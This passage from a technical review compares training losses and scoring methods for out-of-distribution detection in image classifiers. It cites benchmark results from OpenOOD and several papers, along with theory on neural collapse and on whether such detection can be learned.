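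They used one architecture throughout but took other settings from earlier papers, so the amount of training could still differ. Sun and colleagues, for example, had trained their contrastive network five times as long as their cross-entropy network. Most of the five test sets were far-OOD. When trained on CIFAR-100, CIDER averaged 0.877 on those five but only 0.733 on CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues had measured 0.780 on the same CIFAR-100/CIFAR-10 pair with ordinary cross-entropy and softmax confidence.

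A fair test would give every loss the same network, training length and data augmentation. Contrastive methods rely on altered copies of each picture, but better alterations can help cross-entropy too. Zhang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, trained an ImageNet classifier with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture. This raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822 with the same loss and the same OOD scoring method.

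Test images must also not be used for tuning. Many earlier papers chose their settings using the OOD test sets. OpenOOD provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test sets, and requires the same of outliers used in training.

Familiar test pictures can also influence the detector being tested. In *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) enclose each class's feature vectors in a set of cones. As they describe it, the length of each cone depends on both training pictures and familiar test pictures, which would make those test pictures easier to accept. They report leading results on CIFAR-100 with supervised contrastive features but only competitive results with cross-entropy features, so the best score may depend on the loss.

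The score is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because a network trained only with a contrastive loss has no logits. Researchers can use one feature-based score for every network, but it may suit one loss better than another. They can also use the best score for each loss, but then they are comparing combinations of loss and score.

### Triplet loss against cross-entropy

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) used the second design. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses, using OpenOOD's data splits and the same training length throughout. They tuned each loss for accuracy on familiar validation pictures. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

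| Training set | Loss | Accuracy | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |

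The other two losses, one based on class prototypes and one on ranking, were about as accurate as cross-entropy. The ranking loss matched triplet loss on CIFAR-10, but neither detected OOD images as well as cross-entropy on the two larger sets of classes.

Triplet loss is only a relative of the losses in SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning. It takes an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class, and computes

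$$L = \max\big(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1\big),$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between feature vectors. If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.4 and the negative at 0.9, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the negative is at 1.4 or farther. SimCLR instead compares the anchor with every other picture in the batch at once.

With many classes, a randomly chosen negative is often already far enough away that the network learns nothing from it. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Genç and colleagues therefore picked negatives that were farther away than the positive but still within the margin. Accuracy remained poor, and they suspect that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes. The weak detection on ImageNet-200 is probably due to this failure to learn good features, so we can conclude little from it about contrastive training in general.

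Genç and colleagues also scored the two kinds of network differently. They used the entropy of the softmax probabilities for the cross-entropy networks and the distance to the nearest training picture for the triplet networks. They say that their results don't isolate the effect of the loss. OpenOOD's results suggest that the score explains the triplet networks' lead on CIFAR-10. In OpenOOD, a cross-entropy ResNet-18 with a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.906 on near-OOD pictures and 0.930 on far-OOD ones, better than triplet loss on both.

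### CIDER and outlier exposure in OpenOOD

Genç and colleagues left out losses that need special augmentation or large batches, which excluded the best-known contrastive losses. OpenOOD includes some of them. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
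|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| CIDER, nearest neighbours | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.690 | 0.922 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax confidence | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

When both used the same kind of score, CIDER beat cross-entropy on far-OOD pictures for CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, by about 0.02 on both. It was no better on near-OOD pictures anywhere in the table. On CIFAR-100, CIDER reached 0.731 on near-OOD pictures, compared with 0.803 for the softmax confidence of a cross-entropy network. The small near-OOD gap on ImageNet-200 could be chance, since CIDER's results there varied by almost 0.02 between runs.

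Cross-entropy networks can also use scoring methods that CIDER can't. On the full ImageNet, the best method applied to an ordinary cross-entropy network removes much of the activation in a late layer before computing the logits. It reached 0.782 on near-OOD images and 0.957 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, a form of cross-entropy, did better than CIDER on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

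In OpenOOD, CSI classified 91.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy and the 94.8% that Tack and colleagues had originally reported for CSI. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 61.6%, against 77.3% for cross-entropy. Zhang's team used each method's official settings whenever possible, but the low accuracy suggests that this version of CSI was not trained as well as the original. A standard benchmark can therefore put a method at a disadvantage, just as a method's own paper can favour it.

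Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC on both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, although earlier tests had found little benefit from it on near-OOD pictures. The choice of outliers probably explains the difference. For the CIFAR networks, OpenOOD takes the outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures resemble those outliers even though the classes don't overlap. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883 but far-OOD AUROC only from 0.778 to 0.814. On ImageNet-200, it lowered far-OOD AUROC slightly. Zhang's team concluded that outliers help mainly when the test pictures resemble them.

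### When contrastive features help or hurt

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) ran one of the more tightly controlled comparisons in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss or MoCo, keeping the batch size, learning rate and types of augmentation the same. MoCo needs no labels and resembles SimCLR, but takes its negatives from a stored queue of recent feature vectors.

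They tried two scores on each network: a kernel density over all the training features, which ignores the labels, and the Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian fitted to each class. The table gives AUROC as kernel density / Mahalanobis.

| Training set → OOD set | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.950 / 0.891 | 0.962 / 0.950 | 0.574 / 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.883 / 0.875 | 0.882 / 0.902 | 0.576 / 0.784 |
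| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.853 / 0.858 | 0.828 / 0.818 | 0.567 / 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.726 / 0.731 | 0.736 / 0.746 | 0.569 / 0.614 |

When only Mahalanobis scores are compared on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, supervised contrastive training shows a gain of 0.059 over cross-entropy. The gain shrinks to 0.012 when each network uses the score that works better for it. On the other three dataset pairs, this second comparison gives differences of +0.019, −0.030 and +0.015.

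MoCo's results depend even more on which score is used. Keshtmand and colleagues found that its features vary strongly in more directions than those of the other networks, presumably because telling individual pictures apart requires many kinds of information. A kernel density treats all directions alike, so ordinary variation among familiar pictures can hide an unfamiliar one. A Gaussian fitted to each class measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction.

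The extra information helped on some far-OOD sets. With Mahalanobis distance, MoCo trained on CIFAR-10 detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.988, against 0.931 for cross-entropy. But MoCo did much worse than cross-entropy on near-OOD pictures. Keshtmand and colleagues point out that MoCo's features for each class look much like its features for the whole dataset. The features may therefore capture what familiar pictures have in common, which near-OOD pictures tend to share. MoCo can also do badly on far-OOD pictures. When trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.398 on the same digits, which is worse than guessing.

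Fixed settings may have put MoCo at a disadvantage, because the temperature was 0.07 and Sehwag and colleagues had found that low temperatures harm detection. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, their own label-free network, SSD, reached 0.906, while MoCo reached 0.784. Two label-free contrastive methods can therefore differ more from each other than supervised contrastive training differs from cross-entropy.

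### Both losses favour the same class geometry

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the cross-entropy and supervised contrastive losses are lowest for the same arrangement of the training pictures' feature vectors. This makes small differences between the two kinds of training less surprising. The proof mainly assumes that the classes are equally common, that the vectors have limited length, and that the network can place each training picture's vector anywhere. With $K$ classes, the vectors also need at least $K-1$ entries.

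In the best arrangement, all training pictures of a class have the same vector. The class vectors have equal length, and the angle between any two has cosine $-1/(K-1)$. This shape, called a regular simplex, is the evenly spread arrangement from Pearce and colleagues' analysis.

A short calculation shows why the classes can't be farther apart. If $K$ vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the squared length of their sum is

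$$K + K(K-1)\,c.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$.

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues observed that the features of each class draw together when cross-entropy training continues after the training error reaches zero, an effect called neural collapse. Graf and colleagues show that reaching the lowest possible loss produces such a collapse, and not only with cross-entropy.

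This weakens one argument for contrastive training, which is that it preserves features a classifier would discard. At its optimum, the supervised contrastive loss removes all differences between training pictures of the same class, just as cross-entropy does. The argument fits SimCLR and MoCo better, because they push different pictures of the same class apart.

The theorem describes only the vectors of training pictures, so it doesn't imply that both losses are equally good for detection. Two networks that arrange cats and dogs identically could still place an aeroplane in entirely different positions. Any difference in detection must come from how training approaches the optimum and how the network generalises to other pictures.

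Graf and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the supervised contrastive loss brought the features closer to the simplex than cross-entropy did and made each class more compact. They also replaced some labels with random ones and counted the steps needed to fit the training set. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels with cross-entropy, but faster with the contrastive loss. Beyond a certain share, the network trained with the contrastive loss did not fit the data within the training budget.

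They attribute this to interactions within a batch. Each cross-entropy term involves one picture, while each contrastive term depends on the picture's similarity to many others, so a wrong label conflicts with more of the data. Architecture also limits how close a network can get to the simplex. A standard ResNet ends in a ReLU, so every entry of its feature vector is zero or positive, and no two such vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. Ten classes therefore can't reach the ideal angle of about 96 degrees.

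Graf and colleagues didn't measure OOD detection, and they left out the projection head that contrastive methods normally use. So we don't know how much of any gain in detection comes from these training dynamics and how much from augmentation, longer training or a better-suited score.

### Limits on any feature-based method

No score computed from feature vectors can separate two pictures that have the same vector. The network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks came close to this case with dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537 (0.5 is chance).

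For larger networks, Li's team measured this overlap with the linear classifier mentioned earlier, which they call an oracle. They train it on OOD examples that a real detector wouldn't have, and define its error as one minus its AUROC.

The largest model tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, is a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on internet-scale data. With ImageNet as the familiar data and new classes as the near-OOD set, its error was still more than 5%. Across twelve models, this error fell extremely slowly as model and data size increased. The best of six practical scores was consistently worse than the oracle, and much of that gap came from features that don't help with the particular OOD set. Combining feature distance with softmax confidence didn't reliably close the gap.

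The oracle is a linear classifier, so its 5% error isn't a strict lower limit for every feature-based method, although Li's team call it irreducible. If familiar vectors formed a ring around the OOD ones, no straight boundary could separate the two groups, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The 5% is better read as an estimate of how hard the problem is, even with examples of the new classes.

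Pre-training can bring larger gains than changing the loss. In OpenOOD, a linear classifier on a smaller DINOv2 model beat a fully supervised network of the same design on every OOD test. DINOv2 was trained on far more images, so the result doesn't show that training without labels is better in itself.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, examine a case where training on labels does especially little to preserve useful features. If every training image is a tissue slide, recognizing that an image is a slide doesn't help predict its class. They prove that a representation that keeps only what is needed to predict the label contains no information about the domain. Real networks don't compress this completely, so the theorem describes a tendency. Supervised contrastive training relies on the same labels, so the tendency could apply there too.

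They trained ResNet-50s on datasets that each cover one domain, such as satellite pictures, leaf diseases or playing cards. The table gives average AUROC over ten of these datasets, with nearest-neighbour distance as the score. The methods in the last two rows first use DINOv2 features to reject pictures from other domains.

| Network | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.761 | 0.911 |
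| Supervised contrastive | 0.780 | 0.878 |
| DINOv2, without further training | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Cross-entropy with DINOv2 filter | 0.758 | 0.992 |
| Supervised contrastive with DINOv2 filter | 0.762 | 0.990 |

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the cross-entropy networks started from pre-trained weights and trained for 300 epochs, while the contrastive ones started from scratch and trained for 500. Pre-training may explain why cross-entropy did better on other domains. The filter made a much larger difference there than the choice of loss, but neither approach was good at detecting new classes within the same domain.

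### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

A more general question is whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 work, Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the training set grows. The same algorithm has to work for every problem in a given family, without any OOD inputs in its training data.

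Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the errors of a rule $h$ on familiar and OOD inputs. They prove that learnability requires

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Here "inf" means the lowest error that the available rules can reach or approach. Achieving the lowest error on familiar inputs must not require extra errors on OOD inputs.

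Overlapping distributions violate this condition. In the earlier example, familiar inputs are centred on 0 and OOD inputs on 2, both with variance 1. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if both kinds are equally common, even the best rule is wrong 16% of the time. The best threshold also depends on $\pi$, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

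Even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, the available rules can be too limited to separate them. Suppose the only possible inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and a detector can accept only an unbroken range. Inputs 1 and 3 are familiar and equally common, while 2 is OOD and makes up a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs. Accepting all three gives an error of $\pi$, while accepting only 1 gives $(1-\pi)/2$. The first rule is better if fewer than a third of inputs are OOD and the second if more are, but we can't tell which case applies from familiar data.

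Fang and colleagues study the case when there are finitely many possible inputs and familiar inputs don't overlap with unfamiliar ones. They prove that accept-or-reject detection is then learnable if and only if the detector can use every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. An algorithm can then accept the inputs it has seen and reject all others. This is useless for photographs, because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized pictures and such a detector would reject practically every new photograph of a cat.

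Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one training set size to be enough for every problem in the family, while non-uniform learnability lets the required size vary by problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases.
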